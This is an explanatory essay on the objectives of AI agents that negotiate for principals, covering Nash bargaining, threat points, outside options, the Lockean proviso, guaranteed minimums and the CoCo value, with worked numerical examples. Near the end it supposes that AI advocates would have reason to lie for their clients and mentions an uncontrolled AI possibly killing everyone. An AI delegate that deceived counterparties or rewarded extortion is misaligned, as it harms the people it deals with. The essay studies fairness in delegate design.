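# Replacing threat points with fairness norms in the bargaining objectives of AI delegates

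## How a threat changes what an AI delegate can win

An AI delegate is an AI agent that negotiates for a person, firm or state, which economists call its principal, and usually has the authority to settle. Such agents predate today's language models. According to *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), computer scientists were already surveying the methods and open problems of automated negotiation for self-interested principals in 2001, and the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition later set hand-coded bargaining strategies against one another. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) lists supply contracts, radio spectrum, legal disputes and international diplomacy as areas where AI agents increasingly act as intermediaries.

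A delegate needs an objective, a rule for scoring possible agreements. The standard one in bargaining theory, from the mathematician John Nash, multiplies the two sides' gains over what each would get if the talks failed, and favors the agreement with the largest product. *Differentiable Normative Guidance* treats matching this rule's result, plus a guarantee that neither side ends up worse off than without a deal, as the core of what makes a negotiating agent trustworthy. Under such an objective, a party wins more if it can do well alone or can hurt the other side. Fair delegates are a proposed alternative whose objective replaces the payoffs from failed talks, Nash's rule, or both with a fairness norm.

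### The bargaining problem and the Nash solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, represented a negotiation between two parties as a set of points on a graph. Each point is a possible agreement, and its coordinates are the agreement's utilities to party A and party B. These are von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, which measure how strongly a party prefers one prospect to another, including gambles. Because the parties can agree to toss a weighted coin between two deals, any point on the straight line between two available points is also available. The set is bounded, since neither party can gain without limit. The problem also includes a disagreement point, which is the pair of payoffs the parties get if they reach no agreement.

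Nash assumed two highly rational parties of equal bargaining skill who know each other's preferences. He did not model their offers and counter-offers. He wrote down conditions that any sensible answer should meet, and in plain words they come to four:

- The answer does not depend on the scale of the utilities. These have no natural zero or unit, so multiplying all of A's numbers by ten should change nothing.
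- No other available agreement is better for both parties.
- If the problem looks the same from both sides, both get the same payoff.
- If the parties would pick some agreement from a large set of options, they would still pick it after losing some of the options they had passed over.

The only rule that meets all four conditions is to maximise the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point. The proof rescales both utilities so that the agreement with the largest product is at (1, 1) and the disagreement point is at (0, 0). No available point can then have payoffs totalling more than 2, because some mixture of that point with (1, 1) would have a product above 1. The set of available points therefore fits inside a large square that is symmetrical between the parties and has one side on the line where payoffs total 2. For the square, the only answer that meets the efficiency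 and symmetry conditions is (1, 1). Cutting the square down to the original set removes only options that the parties did not choose, so the answer stays at (1, 1).

In Nash's example, two people, Bill and Jack, can barter nine objects but have no money. The product of their gains is largest when Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60, so the solution does not in general give equal gains. If they also have money, and a unit of utility is worth the same amount of it to both, they should first make the trades that raise their total gain most and then equalize their gains with a payment. Bill keeps the ball in this case, because he values it more than Jack does. The total gain is 18, and each gains 9.

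Nash described the solution both as what rational parties should expect and as a "fair bargain", and the two readings have coexisted ever since. The predictive reading gained support in 1982, when Ariel Rubinstein derived essentially the same solution from a game in which two parties alternate offers and both lose from delay. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* uses that result as a benchmark of efficiency for language-model negotiators. This benchmark is more a target than a description of current practice, because the dominant methods in AI negotiation research produce outcomes well short of the best both sides could have had, according to *Differentiable Normative Guidance*.

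### Dividing 100

Suppose that A and B can divide 100 if they agree, that each values money at face value, and that either can also pay the other out of its own pocket. Write dA and dB for their payoffs if the talks fail. A's share x maximises (x − dA)(100 − x − dB), and setting the derivative to zero gives

x = 50 + (dA − dB)/2.

B gets the rest. Each side recovers its disagreement payoff and the two split the remainder equally.

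| Situation | dA | dB | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side has anything without a deal | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| A can earn 40 alone | 40 | 0 | 70 | 30 |
| A can earn 35 alone | 35 | 0 | 67.5 | 32.5 |
| A can spend 5 to cost B 40 | −5 | −40 | 67.5 | 32.5 |
| A can spend 40 to cost B 40 | −40 | −40 | 50 | 50 |
| A can spend 5 to cost B 120 | −5 | −120 | 107.5 | −7.5 |

The disagreement payoffs affect the terms only through the difference between them. Lowering B's disagreement payoff by one unit gains A half a unit, the same as raising A's own by one unit. A therefore gets the same terms whether it can make 35 by honest work elsewhere or can give up 5 to reduce B's payoff by 40. A threat improves a side's terms whenever carrying it out would hurt the other side more, and has no effect if it would hurt both equally.

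In the last row, B gives A the entire 100 and pays another 7.5 on top. B would have been better off never meeting A, but the settlement satisfies all four of Nash's conditions because B would lose 120 by refusing. This is extortion, and the objective of a delegate that maximises the Nash product for its principal has no term that distinguishes extortion from trade.

If the talks succeed, A benefits from the threat without spending the 5 to carry it out. The threat can still cause waste, because an A that starts with nothing to fall back on would spend up to 17.5 on the means to make the threat in the fourth row, and that spending produces nothing to divide. The parties are also certain to avoid the harm only if, as Nash assumes, each knows the other's preferences. Real negotiators misjudge each other and talks sometimes fail, in which case B may lose the 40.

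### Choosing a threat

The 1950 paper did not cover the harmful cases in the table because it considered only situations in which neither party can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953) extended the theory to situations in which threats can play a role.

*Cooperative Strategic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2017) restates the extended model, which has two stages. In the first, each player declares a threat, the course of action it will follow if negotiations break down. The two threats together determine the disagreement point. In the second, the players coordinate on an efficient outcome and share the gains over that point. Because both can foresee the second stage, each chooses its threat for its effect on the settlement. A disagreement point that one or both players have chosen or worsened in this way is a threat point.

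Suppose both sides in the 100-unit example can make threats. A can still give up 5 to make B lose 40, and B can now give up 10 to make A lose 30. If only A threatens, A gets 67.5. If only B threatens, A gets 40. If both do, the disagreement payoffs are −35 for A and −50 for B, and A gets 57.5. Each side does better by threatening, whatever the other does. Because the settlement always adds up to 100, the choice of threats is zero-sum, even though the bargaining as a whole is not. Failed talks, which would have left both sides at zero without threats, now leave them with a combined loss of 85.

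Kohlberg and Neyman credit Lloyd Shapley with a compact version for the case of free transfers. Let s be the largest total that the players can reach together. Then form a second game in which A tries to make the gap between its own payoff and B's as large as possible while B tries to make it small, and let d be the gap that results from best play. A gets s/2 + d/2 and B gets s/2 − d/2. The formula for dividing 100 is the same expression with s equal to 100. Their example has A choosing a row and B a column, with A's payoff first:

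| | B chooses left | B chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses top | 2, 1 | −1, −2 |
| A chooses bottom | −2, −1 | 1, 2 |

The settlement gives A 2 and B 1, although the possible payoffs are symmetrical. The best total is 3, so an even split would give each player 1.5. But if A chooses the top row, A finishes one unit ahead of B whatever B does, and B has no comparable move. The gap d is therefore 1, which shifts half a unit from B to A. All of A's advantage comes from what A could do to B, since the most that either player can guarantee alone is 0.

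Once talks have failed, A has no selfish reason to give up 5 to hurt B, so B can ignore the threat if it expects A to back down. Nash's model therefore needs some way to bind A to its threat. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, extended the reasoning to repeated games in which players can sign contracts, and argued that enforcing threats is much less of a problem there than in Nash's one-off setting. For AI delegates, enforcement is partly an engineering problem, since a principal could in principle fix the delegate's response to failed talks beforehand, leaving it no discretion.

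Legal penalties and other punishments can also reduce what a threat earns. Kohlberg and Neyman extend the model to many players and consider a large group that needs a regulator's approval before it can produce anything. The power to refuse is worth 25% of the group's output to the regulator. Two regulators' positions are together worth 42% if the group needs both approvals and 8.5% if it needs only one. If refusing without a valid reason exposes a single regulator to an expected penalty equal to a fraction c of the lost output, the value of the position is multiplied by (1 − c)². An expected penalty of half the lost output cuts the regulator's 25% to a little over 6%, even though the regulator never refuses and so never incurs the penalty.

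### Outside options and threats to harm

An outside option is what a party can get by leaving the talks and dealing elsewhere or acting alone, such as the 40 that A can earn by itself. A would take that 40 if the talks failed, and doing so requires nothing from B. By contrast, A would rather not carry out its threat to spend 5 to cost B 40, and the threat's only use is the damage to B.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) includes a test scenario in which the chief of operations at Miami International Airport negotiates landing fees with an airline. The test varies whether the airline's tone is calm or aggressive and whether its threat is subtle or obvious. In this setting, an airline that could move its flights to a rival airport would have an outside option, while one that threatened to fund a baseless lawsuit unless the fees came down would be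 making a threat to harm. Other cases are harder to classify. If the airport has built a terminal for this one airline, the airline's departure would hurt it badly, and whether that counts as harm depends on what the airport was entitled to expect. Nash's formula doesn't distinguish a threat to harm from an outside option, because all it uses about a failed negotiation is each side's payoff.

### The moral objection and a reply

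The best-known moral example of the subject comes from a 1954 lecture by the Cambridge philosopher R. B. Braithwaite. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021), he was the first professional philosopher to apply game theory formally to ethics. Braithwaite (1955) imagined two neighbours, a jazz trumpeter and a classical pianist, who disturb each other by playing, and asked how an arbitrator should divide the evenings between them. Each man would most like to play alone. Without an arrangement, the trumpeter would rather they both play at once than have silence, while the pianist would rather have silence.

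Braithwaite first treated the dispute as a contest over relative advantage, then moved the two men to the best outcome that preserved the contest's result. Nash's model of threats follows the same order. To compare the men's utilities, Braithwaite derived a common unit from a geometrical argument about the structure of the game. The trumpeter received 26 evenings to the pianist's 17 because he minded the noise less, so a breakdown would hurt him less.

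The philosopher John Rawls discussed the case in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and rejected the result, writing, "To each according to his threat advantage is not a conception of justice." In a passage of *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001), cited in Otsuka's *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (2025), he argued that bargaining advantages build up in any society through history and luck, and must be removed before free and equal people can reach a fair agreement. His earlier paper *Justice as Fairness* (1958) already contained this idea. Its parties are equal enough in power that none can dominate the others, and nobody may tailor the principles to his own position.

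Rawls limited the 1958 paper to what he called practices, meaning activities defined by a system of rules, and expressly set aside the justice of particular actions. A single hard bargain between two firms falls outside that scope. The objective that a developer installs in every copy of an AI delegate is closer to a practice, because it works as a general rule for many negotiations. Rawls's argument therefore applies more strongly to the design of delegates than to any one settlement they reach.

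Defenders of bargaining power answer that a morality of cooperation has to benefit everyone who takes part, and that terms may fail to do so if they ignore what people could get otherwise. A line of social-contract thinkers from Thomas Hobbes to David Gauthier starts from this idea of mutual advantage. The reply has force when one side can do better alone than under an equal split. Suppose A can earn 60 alone, B can earn nothing alone, and together they can earn 100. An equal split offers A only 50, so A leaves, B gets nothing, and they lose the 40 extra units they could have shared. Any workable agreement has to meet a participation constraint, the condition that each side gets at least as much from the deal as it would without one.

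The same test applies to the threat. If A's only alternative is to spend 5 on harming B, A ends at −5 if the talks fail, so an equal split, which gives it 50, leaves it 55 better off. Mutual advantage does not require B to hand over another 17.5, since every division that leaves A above −5 and B above −40 is better for both than a breakdown. The participation constraint sets a minimum for each side's share but doesn't determine how the parties should divide the rest. So the reply justifies respecting outside options, at least as minimums, but gives only a little support for rewarding threats. Gauthier himself did not accept gains from worsening another's position as a basis for bargaining.

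The remaining defence is practical. If A has bound itself to carry out its threat unless it gets 67.5, B does better to accept 32.5 than to lose 40. This gives B a reason to give in once A has committed itself, but it doesn't show that the terms are fair. The prospect of B giving in is also what gave A a reason to make the commitment.

### The parts of the objective that can change

Nash's objective multiplies two gains, each measured as a payoff minus a starting number, and the two starting numbers form the reference point. Nash used the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if the talks fail, but the formula allows others. When A threatens to spend 5 to make B lose 40, a delegate could count gains from (0, 0) and propose 50 each. The same delegate could still count from (40, 0) when A can truly earn 40 alone. The reference point could also be an equal split, or a moral baseline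 from which the designer has removed anything either side gained by harming or coercing the other.

The division rule turns a reference point into one agreement. Nash's rule maximises the product of the gains, the egalitarian solution makes the gains equal, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could hope for. Changing the division rule does not by itself deal with threats. When the parties can transfer money freely, as in the 100-unit example, all three rules give A 67.5 if they start from the threat point. The division rule can also affect which threats are worth making. *Threat Equilibria and Fair Settlements in Cooperative Games* studies this with a model in which players first select threats and a settlement function then determines the outcome.

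The choice of reference point and division rule also depends on what the chooser knows about its own position. A principal that knows it holds the stronger threat will favour a threat point, but it would have no such reason if it had to settle on an objective before learning whether it would be A or B. Rawls's veil of ignorance, part of what he called the original position, is a device for choosing as if without that knowledge.

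## Bargaining from an equal split or a moral baseline

A designer who wants to keep Nash's rule but prevent threats from improving a party's terms can change the two numbers from which the rule measures the parties' gains. When the parties can pay each other in money, the formula for dividing 100 turns those numbers directly into a split, so choosing them effectively sets the terms. The designer therefore needs a reason for the choice that does not depend on who could hurt whom.

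### Counting gains from an equal split

The simplest candidate for the reference point is an equal split, (50, 50). If A and B are dividing 100 units of money, no division gives both more than 50, so Nash's rule returns the reference point itself.

The rule does more when the parties want different things. Suppose A and B must share two goods that they can split in any proportion. A values the first good at 80 and the second at 20, while B values them at 40 and 60. Half of each good gives both parties 50. If A takes all of the first and B all of the second, A gets 80 and B gets 60, which is the Nash solution when gains are measured from (0, 0). Measured from the equal split, though, A gains 30 and B only 10. The product of these gains is largest if A also gives B a sixteenth of the first good, which leaves A with 75 and B with 62.5.

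The reference point in this example is half of each good, so the delegate needs only each side's own valuation of that bundle. If the designer had defined the equal split as equal utility, the delegate would also need a common scale for comparing A's satisfaction with B's, which Nash deliberately left out of his theory.

To split the gain from a deal equally, the delegate has to know how large the gain is. If a seller's cost is 30 and the buyer values the item at 130, the deal creates 100 of value, and an equal split sets the price at 80. If the seller falsely convinces both delegates that its cost is 60, the price rises to 95. Nash's rule is open to the same deceit, as is any formula that depends on both sides' valuations. A problem specific to equal shares is deciding who counts as a party. A firm bargaining with one other party could claim two thirds of the gain instead of half by appearing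 as two subsidiaries.

A more serious complaint is that an equal split ignores how the parties came to have something to divide. Gächter and Riedl (2003), in *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims*, tested whether people ignore it too. In Vienna, 45 pairs of students played two department heads who share a salary budget. In each pair, the student who scored better on a general knowledge quiz got a claim to 1,660 points, and the other got a claim to 830. The budget then had an 11 in 12 chance of shrinking from 2,490 points to 2,050, too little to meet both claims. The pairs had 15 minutes to negotiate a division by computer, and if they failed, both students got only a fee for turning up.

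Since both fallbacks were zero, Nash's rule gives each side half, and people in earlier symmetrical experiments had almost always split equally. The quiz winners got 60.5% on average. Only 11% of the agreements were equal splits, and the most common agreement gave the winner two thirds, in proportion to the claims. Before the talks, the experimenters had asked each student what a neutral arbitrator would call fair. Winners thought the winner should get 64.0%, and losers largely agreed, at 61.6%, although the winners had no extra power over them.

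A delegate that always used an equal split as its baseline would have settled for terms that most people on both sides of this experiment thought unfair. This was an easy case, since the quiz left no doubt about who had earned the larger claim. Even so, among pairs that reached a deal, those in which the winner thought the winner's fair share was larger than the loser did took 737 seconds on average, compared with 435 seconds for pairs with no such gap.

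### When one side can do better alone

A plain equal split breaks the participation constraint when one side can earn more than half of the total alone. If the total is 100 and A can get 70 alone while B can get nothing, A leaves and the other 30 is lost.

Nash's rule cannot select an agreement here when the equal split is the reference point, because it selects only among agreements that leave neither side below that point. Any deal that A would accept leaves B with 30 or less, which is below B's starting number of 50. If a programmer left out the condition that neither side falls below the reference point, the rule would rank an outcome in which both sides get nothing above every available agreement. With gains counted from (50, 50), that outcome scores (−50) × (−50) = 2,500.

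One repair is to split equally unless one party could get more outside the deal, in which case that party gets just what it could get outside. This rule is based on what economists call the outside-option principle. The table compares it with the two simpler rules when B has no outside option.

| A's outside option | Nash solution counted from the outside option | Plain equal split | Equal split unless A does better outside |
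|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| 40 | 70 / 30 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| 70 | 85 / 15 | A leaves: 70 / 0 | 70 / 30 |

The principle began as a prediction about selfish bargainers. Suppose A and B take turns making offers on how to split 100, and each loses equally from delay. If neither has an outside option, they settle close to 50 each. Giving A an outside option worth 40 does not change this. A can threaten to leave unless B offers more than 50, but B knows that A would lose 10 by leaving. If the option is worth 70, A would leave rather than accept less, so B has to offer 70. B has no reason to offer more, since A cannot do better elsewhere.

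Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) argue in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* that the payoffs that belong in Nash's formula depend on why the parties are in a hurry. If they dislike delay, the reference point is what each receives while the talks continue, and outside options only limit what the parties can agree to. If they fear that some event will end the talks for good, the reference point is what each would be left with afterwards. A firm that would earn 40 after a permanent breakdown that might come any day therefore gets 70, while a firm that could earn 40 only by choosing to leave gets 50. A delegate that applies the principle has to know which situation it is in.

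This affects how much a strong principal loses by using a fair delegate. Suppose the delegate settles for 50 on behalf of a principal with an outside option of 40. If only delay hurts the parties during the talks, a loyal delegate could not have won 70 either, though the principal may think the fair delegate gave away 20.

The principle still leaves an incentive to spend money on a better bargaining position, but at different levels of the outside option. Under the Nash solution with outside options as the threat point, A gains half a unit for each unit it adds to its option. Under the principle, A gains nothing until its option reaches 50, then a full unit for each unit above that. Raising the option from 40 to 70 is therefore worth 15 to A under the Nash solution and 20 under the principle. Once its option passes 50, A also gains nothing by agreeing instead of taking the option, so any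 small cost of dealing with B gives it a reason to leave.

### How far people follow unequal fallbacks

Economists have tested these rules on people for decades, with mixed results. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, criticised using outside options as the disagreement payoffs in Nash's formula. They predicted instead that an outside option is irrelevant unless a bargainer would use it, and this prediction did well in their experiment comparing the two approaches.

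Kahn and Munighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, varied several features of the game at once, including the cost of delay, the second mover's outside option and the chance that the talks would break down. The results largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions, and pairs often wasted part of what they could have shared. Players without an outside option demanded more than theory predicted, and players who had one seemed to expect this. Still, when the predictions changed, behaviour moved in the predicted direction.

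If fallback payoffs set the reference point, raising one side's fallback by a pound should raise its settlement by 50 pence. Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) measured this effect in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?* Their subjects knew the sum to be divided and both fallbacks, which the experimenters drew at random in each round from between 5% and 45% of the sum. People responded about half as much as the theory predicts. For example, if the fallbacks are 40 and 10 out of 100, the theory gives the stronger side 65, while half the predicted response gives it 57.5. Anbarci and Feltovich showed that risk aversion could not explain the shortfall, but a simple model in which people also care about the other side's payoff could.

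The fallbacks in that study never reached half of the sum, so an equal split never cost anyone money. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, then tested fallbacks above half. In their experiment, 176 students in Aberdeen bargained in pairs over £10. Each student first earned a fallback by turning strings of letters into numbers at 15 pence a string, and the experimenters gave one student in each pair shorter strings. In just under a quarter of the pairs, one student earned a fallback above £5. In some pairs, both students made a single demand at the same time and got their fallbacks if the demands added up to more than £10. Other pairs could exchange proposals freely for two minutes.

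| | Neither fallback above half | One fallback above half |
|---|---|---|
| Equal splits as a share of agreements, single demands | 54% | 5% |
| Equal splits as a share of agreements, free exchange | 42% | 8% |
| Response to fallbacks as a share of the prediction, single demands | 25% | 72% |
| Response to fallbacks as a share of the prediction, free exchange | 68% | 87% |

The last two rows cover pairs that reached agreement. The equal split was popular when both sides could accept it without losing money and nearly disappeared when one could not, so people seem to apply something close to a participation constraint. The response of 87% is statistically compatible with full use of bargaining power, but it does not show that the pairs measured their gains relative to their fallbacks. The measure adds the effects of a player's own fallback and the other player's, and it would equal 100% whether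 the stronger side got its fallback plus half of the remainder or only its fallback.

Some people accept an equal split even when their fallback is worth more. Anbarci and Feltovich describe a 1982 experiment by Hoffman and Spitzer in which one side's fallback was worth around 80% of the total and the other's was close to nothing. Many pairs still split equally, perhaps because they bargained face to face and had to sign a record of the deal together. AI delegates bargaining for distant principals would not face that social pressure, so they may not reproduce the result.

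People also split equally because they are confused about who is strong. In *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (Agranov, Ali and colleagues, 2025), groups of three divided a prize by majority vote, with one, two or three rounds of proposals before fallback payoffs applied. If Alice, Bob and Carol propose in that order, Carol is in a weak position, although proposing last makes her look strong. Bob, foreseeing her advantage in the last round, would offer Alice enough in the second round to win her vote and leave Carol with nothing. Carol should therefore accept almost any offer from Alice in the first round. With rare exceptions, this holds whatever Carol's fallback is.

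Students at the California Institute of Technology easily identified the weak partner in one-round games. When they formed a two-person majority with that partner, only 9% of their offers were equal, and they kept 77% on average. In three-round games, 62% of such offers were equal, and the proposer kept just over half. Students at the University of California, Irvine moved to equal offers sooner, in two-round games. These generous proposals were nearly the best available, because voters in the complicated games had begun to care about fairness. An AI delegate that could work out who was weak would have one less reason than people do to offer an equal share, so a designer who wants equal splits in complex negotiations would have to build them in.

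### The Lockean proviso

The outside-option principle protects B against a bluff, but it ignores how A would obtain its outside option. Suppose A could get 70 by seizing it from B, leaving B 70 worse off. A would take 70 over an equal share of 50, so the principle gives A 70 and B 30, just as it would if A could earn the 70 by honest work. Nash's formula, with fallbacks of 70 for A and −70 for B, gives A 120 and B −20.

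In *Morals by Agreement*, David Gauthier (1986) restricted what people may bring to the bargaining table with what he called the Lockean proviso, after John Locke's condition on acquiring property. Roughly, it forbids making another person worse off than they would have been without any interaction with you, unless you would otherwise become worse off by the same test. Gauthier's bargainers start with their talents and whatever they could produce alone, not from a threat point or a state of nature in which they have already preyed on each other.

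A delegate that applies the proviso sets each party's baseline at what it would have if the other did not exist. If A's 70 comes from its own work, the 70 counts because A would have it without B. If A would seize it from B, A would have nothing without B, so both sides start from zero and settle at 50 each. A's threat to spend 5 to make B lose 40 is excluded for the same reason.

Whether A's principal will accept the result depends on whether harming B is profitable in itself. A principal who could only spend 5 to hurt B does better with 50 than with a breakdown, so the moral baseline can work without outside enforcement when the harm leaves both sides worse off. A principal who could seize 70 without punishment does better by seizing it, so the baseline violates the participation constraint unless a court or some other outside force makes the harm unprofitable.

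The delegate's hardest task is to decide when the imagined absence begins. Suppose the airport that built a terminal for a single airline spent 40 on it, the terminal is useless to anyone else, and the two now have 100 to divide. If the delegate imagines that the airline vanished today, both sides start from zero and each gets 50, which leaves the airport only 10 ahead after its spending. If the delegate imagines that the airline had never existed, the airport would still have the money, so it starts from 40 and the airline from zero. The airport then gets 70, and each side ends 30 ahead. The proviso does not settle which of these is right, and the choice shifts 20 units between the two sides.

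The proviso also decides some cases badly. An upstream factory poisons the water that a fishery depends on. Cleaning up would cost the factory money that it would have kept if there were no fishery, so the exception for avoiding one's own loss appears to permit the pollution. The proviso also allows a party to profit from danger it did not cause, though not from harm it does. For example, a ship will sink with a loss of 1,000 unless a tugboat rescues it, which would cost the tug 1. The tug did not cause the danger, and the ship would sink without it, so the ship starts at −1,000. Nash's rule and an equal split of the value created by the rescue both set the fee at 500.5.

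### A morality before the bargain

Gauthier wanted to show that people who care only about their own ends would agree to moral rules and would be rational to keep them. Critics object that the proviso is already a moral rule, because it restrains the bargainers before they have agreed to anything. The starting point therefore assumes some of the morality that the bargain was meant to produce. A purely selfish party that could seize 70 has no obvious reason to bargain as if it couldn't.

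Gauthier replies in the book that terms won by coercion stop holding when the coercion ends. He imagines masters who offer to free their slaves if the slaves will keep serving them voluntarily. Compared with slavery, both sides gain, since the masters save the cost of guards and the slaves escape the whip. But once the guards are gone, the freed slaves have no reason to keep serving. People who want an agreement that others will keep willingly must therefore bargain from a starting point without coercion.

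The argument is strongest for long relationships, such as a supply contract that the weaker side could quietly neglect for years. It is weak for a single payment, because once B has paid the extra 17.5, objecting to the terms later will not bring the money back. The argument also assumes that the stronger side cannot easily keep up the pressure.

Gauthier also had to explain why anyone should keep an agreement they never made. In 2013 he answered that keeping to the terms people would have agreed on brings society as close as it can come to a voluntary association. This may appeal to someone who already values voluntary association, but a selfish party need not care about it. Hypothetical agreement alone also does not create an obligation. Most people would agree to almost anything for a large enough payment, but it does not follow that they should do it for free. Gauthier needs a reason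 for picking this hypothetical bargain over the others, and appealing to its fairness would again put morality before the bargain.

His remaining argument is that a disposition to cooperate fairly benefits whoever has it, because other people refuse to cooperate with anyone disposed to exploit them. This holds only if they can recognise the disposition and the exploiter needs their cooperation. The argument therefore fails for a principal that is strong enough to do without them or able to hide what its delegate is built to do. It also fails for a principal that deals with someone who has nothing to offer, because the proviso only binds people who want to cooperate, so the weakest parties get the least protection.

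These objections weaken Gauthier's derivation of morality more than the case for the proviso as a design choice. A developer can decide that its delegates will not count gains from harm simply because it thinks such gains are wrong, without proving that a selfish principal would choose the same. But it then loses Gauthier's argument for persuading selfish principals to accept the rule.

### A guaranteed minimum

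The rescued ship's owner might be able to pay 500.5 easily or might be ruined by it, but a rule that counts gains from any of the baselines discussed so far gives the same answer in both cases. The philosopher Michael Moehler (2010), in *The (Stabilized) Nash Bargaining Solution as a Principle of Distributive Justice*, proposed a rule that treats them differently. He argued that Nash's solution can leave a weak party with too little to live on, and that such a party has no reason to keep cooperating in repeated dealings. His stabilised version first meets each person's basic needs, then divides the rest by relative bargaining power.

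A designer could build this minimum into a delegate in two ways. Suppose again that A can earn 70 alone, B can earn nothing, and B needs 25 to get by. Nash's rule, with gains counted from the outside options, gives A 85 and B 15. If the minimum is a floor, the delegate raises B to 25 and A gets 75. If the minimum is a reference point, the delegate counts gains from 70 for A and 25 for B, splits the remaining 5 equally, and gives A 72.5 and B 27.5.

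Either version requires the delegate to know what B needs, and B has a reason to exaggerate. Claiming a need of 30 instead of 25 earns B an extra 5 under the floor and an extra 2.5 under the reference point. The delegate also has to know whether B's needs are already met elsewhere. If B is negotiating with ten counterparties and each of their delegates guarantees the full minimum, B collects it ten times. A minimum that makes sense for a person has no obvious meaning for a firm, unless the designer treats staying solvent as a basic need.

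The guarantee fails when the deal is too small to cover B's needs after A receives what it could earn alone. If A could earn 70 alone and B needs 35, no division of 100 can satisfy both. The participation constraint rules out giving A less than 70, so B gets at most 30 and needs support from outside the bargain to cover the rest.

A floor also limits extortion without ending it. In the earlier example, where A could threaten B with a loss of 120, a floor of 25 cuts A's share from 107.5 to 75. A still gets 25 more than under an equal split, so A still gains by making the threat. To guarantee a minimum without rewarding threats, a designer would have to combine the floor with a baseline that excludes threats, such as the proviso.

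### Disagreement about the default

Two parties dividing money agree that zero means no money changes hands. There is no such agreed zero when Nash's rule is used to combine the values of many people, or of rival moral outlooks, into one decision about the future. Each participant then scores outcomes by how much better they are than some default, which the rule doesn't specify.

A small example shows how much the outcome depends on the default. Two delegates must choose between policies X and Y. One represents a moral outlook concerned with suffering everywhere, and the other represents an outlook concerned mostly with its own locality. The table gives each outlook's gain from each policy relative to two possible defaults.

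| Default | Policy | Gain for the outlook concerned with all suffering | Gain for the local outlook | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | X | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Status quo | Y | 4 | 6 | 24 |
| Worst possible outcome | X | 10,002 | 12 | 120,024 |
| Worst possible outcome | Y | 10,004 | 8 | 80,032 |

Y wins when gains are measured from the status quo, and X wins when they are measured from the worst possible outcome, even though neither outlook's valuation of either policy has changed. The winner changes because the product depends on proportional changes in each outlook's gain. Moving from X to Y doubles the first outlook's gain over the status quo but raises its gain over the worst outcome by only 0.02%. The worst outcome is so bad by that outlook's standards that almost any policy counts as an enormous gain, so the outlook has almost no influence over the choice between X and Y.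 B was in the same position when it stood to lose 120 from A's threat, because a party with a great deal to lose from the default has little power to bargain above it.

When several outlooks split a charitable budget, the default could be that each spends its own share as it likes. Each outlook often has a project it would rather fund with its share than accept any compromise, so no agreement improves on the default. Bargaining from a neutral zero instead produces compromises, but many participants would rather have kept their shares. The participation constraint therefore matters here too, although the gains are measured by each outlook's values rather than in money.

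If an advanced AI system acts on behalf of everyone alive at its launch, the default could be everyone's death, because an uncontrolled system might kill everyone if people fail to agree on a controlled one. The bargain would then guarantee only that nobody does worse, by their own lights, than if everyone died. However, some people sincerely believe that a world without suffering and without people would be better than most of the alternatives. Few outcomes beat the default for them, so if the bargain must satisfy every participant, a handful of them can block nearly every other outcome. Excluding them requires a rule about whose values are too extreme to count, which is the kind of moral judgment that a neutral default was supposed to make unnecessary.

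The same default rewards dishonesty. A participant who falsely reports that a tolerable outcome is worse than death removes it from the set of possible agreements, and may get something better. If enough people do this, no agreement remains and the default takes effect. Giving each participant a skilled AI advocate would stop the best liars from gaining an edge, but each advocate would still have a reason to lie for its client.

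Some people also want others to fare badly. If the bargain gave full weight to those wishes, a notorious person whom millions want to punish could end up barely better off than dead. One way to reduce this problem is to bargain twice. In the first round, the system scores each outcome for each participant as if everyone else's experiences were exactly as that participant would like them, so a wish to see someone suffer carries no weight. The system bargains on those modified scores, with everyone's death as the disagreement point. The value of the result to each participant, measured by their real preferences, then becomes the disagreement point for a second round, in which everyone's real preferences count. Participants who care about each other's lives can still trade in the second round, but nobody has to accept less than the first round gave them. The procedure still uses everyone's death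 as the first disagreement point, and some people would prefer that outcome.

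## Fallback points that do not reward harmful threats

A delegate that measures gains from an equal split or a moral baseline uses a starting point from outside the game, so someone must first decide what is equal or what counts as harm. Other proposals stay closer to Nash's approach and start from what the parties would do if talks failed, but they differ over which of those actions should affect the settlement.

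### The CoCo value

*Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai, 2011) defines the cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value, for two players who can pay each other in money. Kalai and Kalai split any such game into two simpler ones. In the cooperative part, each player receives the average of the two players' payoffs, so their interests are identical. In the competitive part, each receives half the difference between its own payoff and the other's, so one player's gain is the other's loss. The two parts add up to the original game, because (a + b)/2 + (a − b)/2 = a. A player's CoCo value is the best result of the cooperative part plus its payoff when both players play the competitive part optimally.

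In their example, two hot-dog vendors each choose between an airport with 40 customers and a beach with 100. If they choose the same place, they split its customers equally. A makes $1 per customer and B makes $2. The table gives A's profit first.

| | B goes to the airport | B goes to the beach |
|---|---|---|
| A goes to the airport | 20, 40 | 40, 200 |
| A goes to the beach | 100, 80 | 50, 100 |

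The largest total is 240, with A at the airport and B at the beach, so the cooperative part gives each vendor 120. In the competitive part, A does better at the beach whatever B does, and B's best reply is to go there too. A then trails B by 50, and this part uses half the difference, giving −25 to A and 25 to B. The CoCo values are therefore 95 for A and 145 for B. To reach them, A goes to the airport, B goes to the beach, and B pays A 55.

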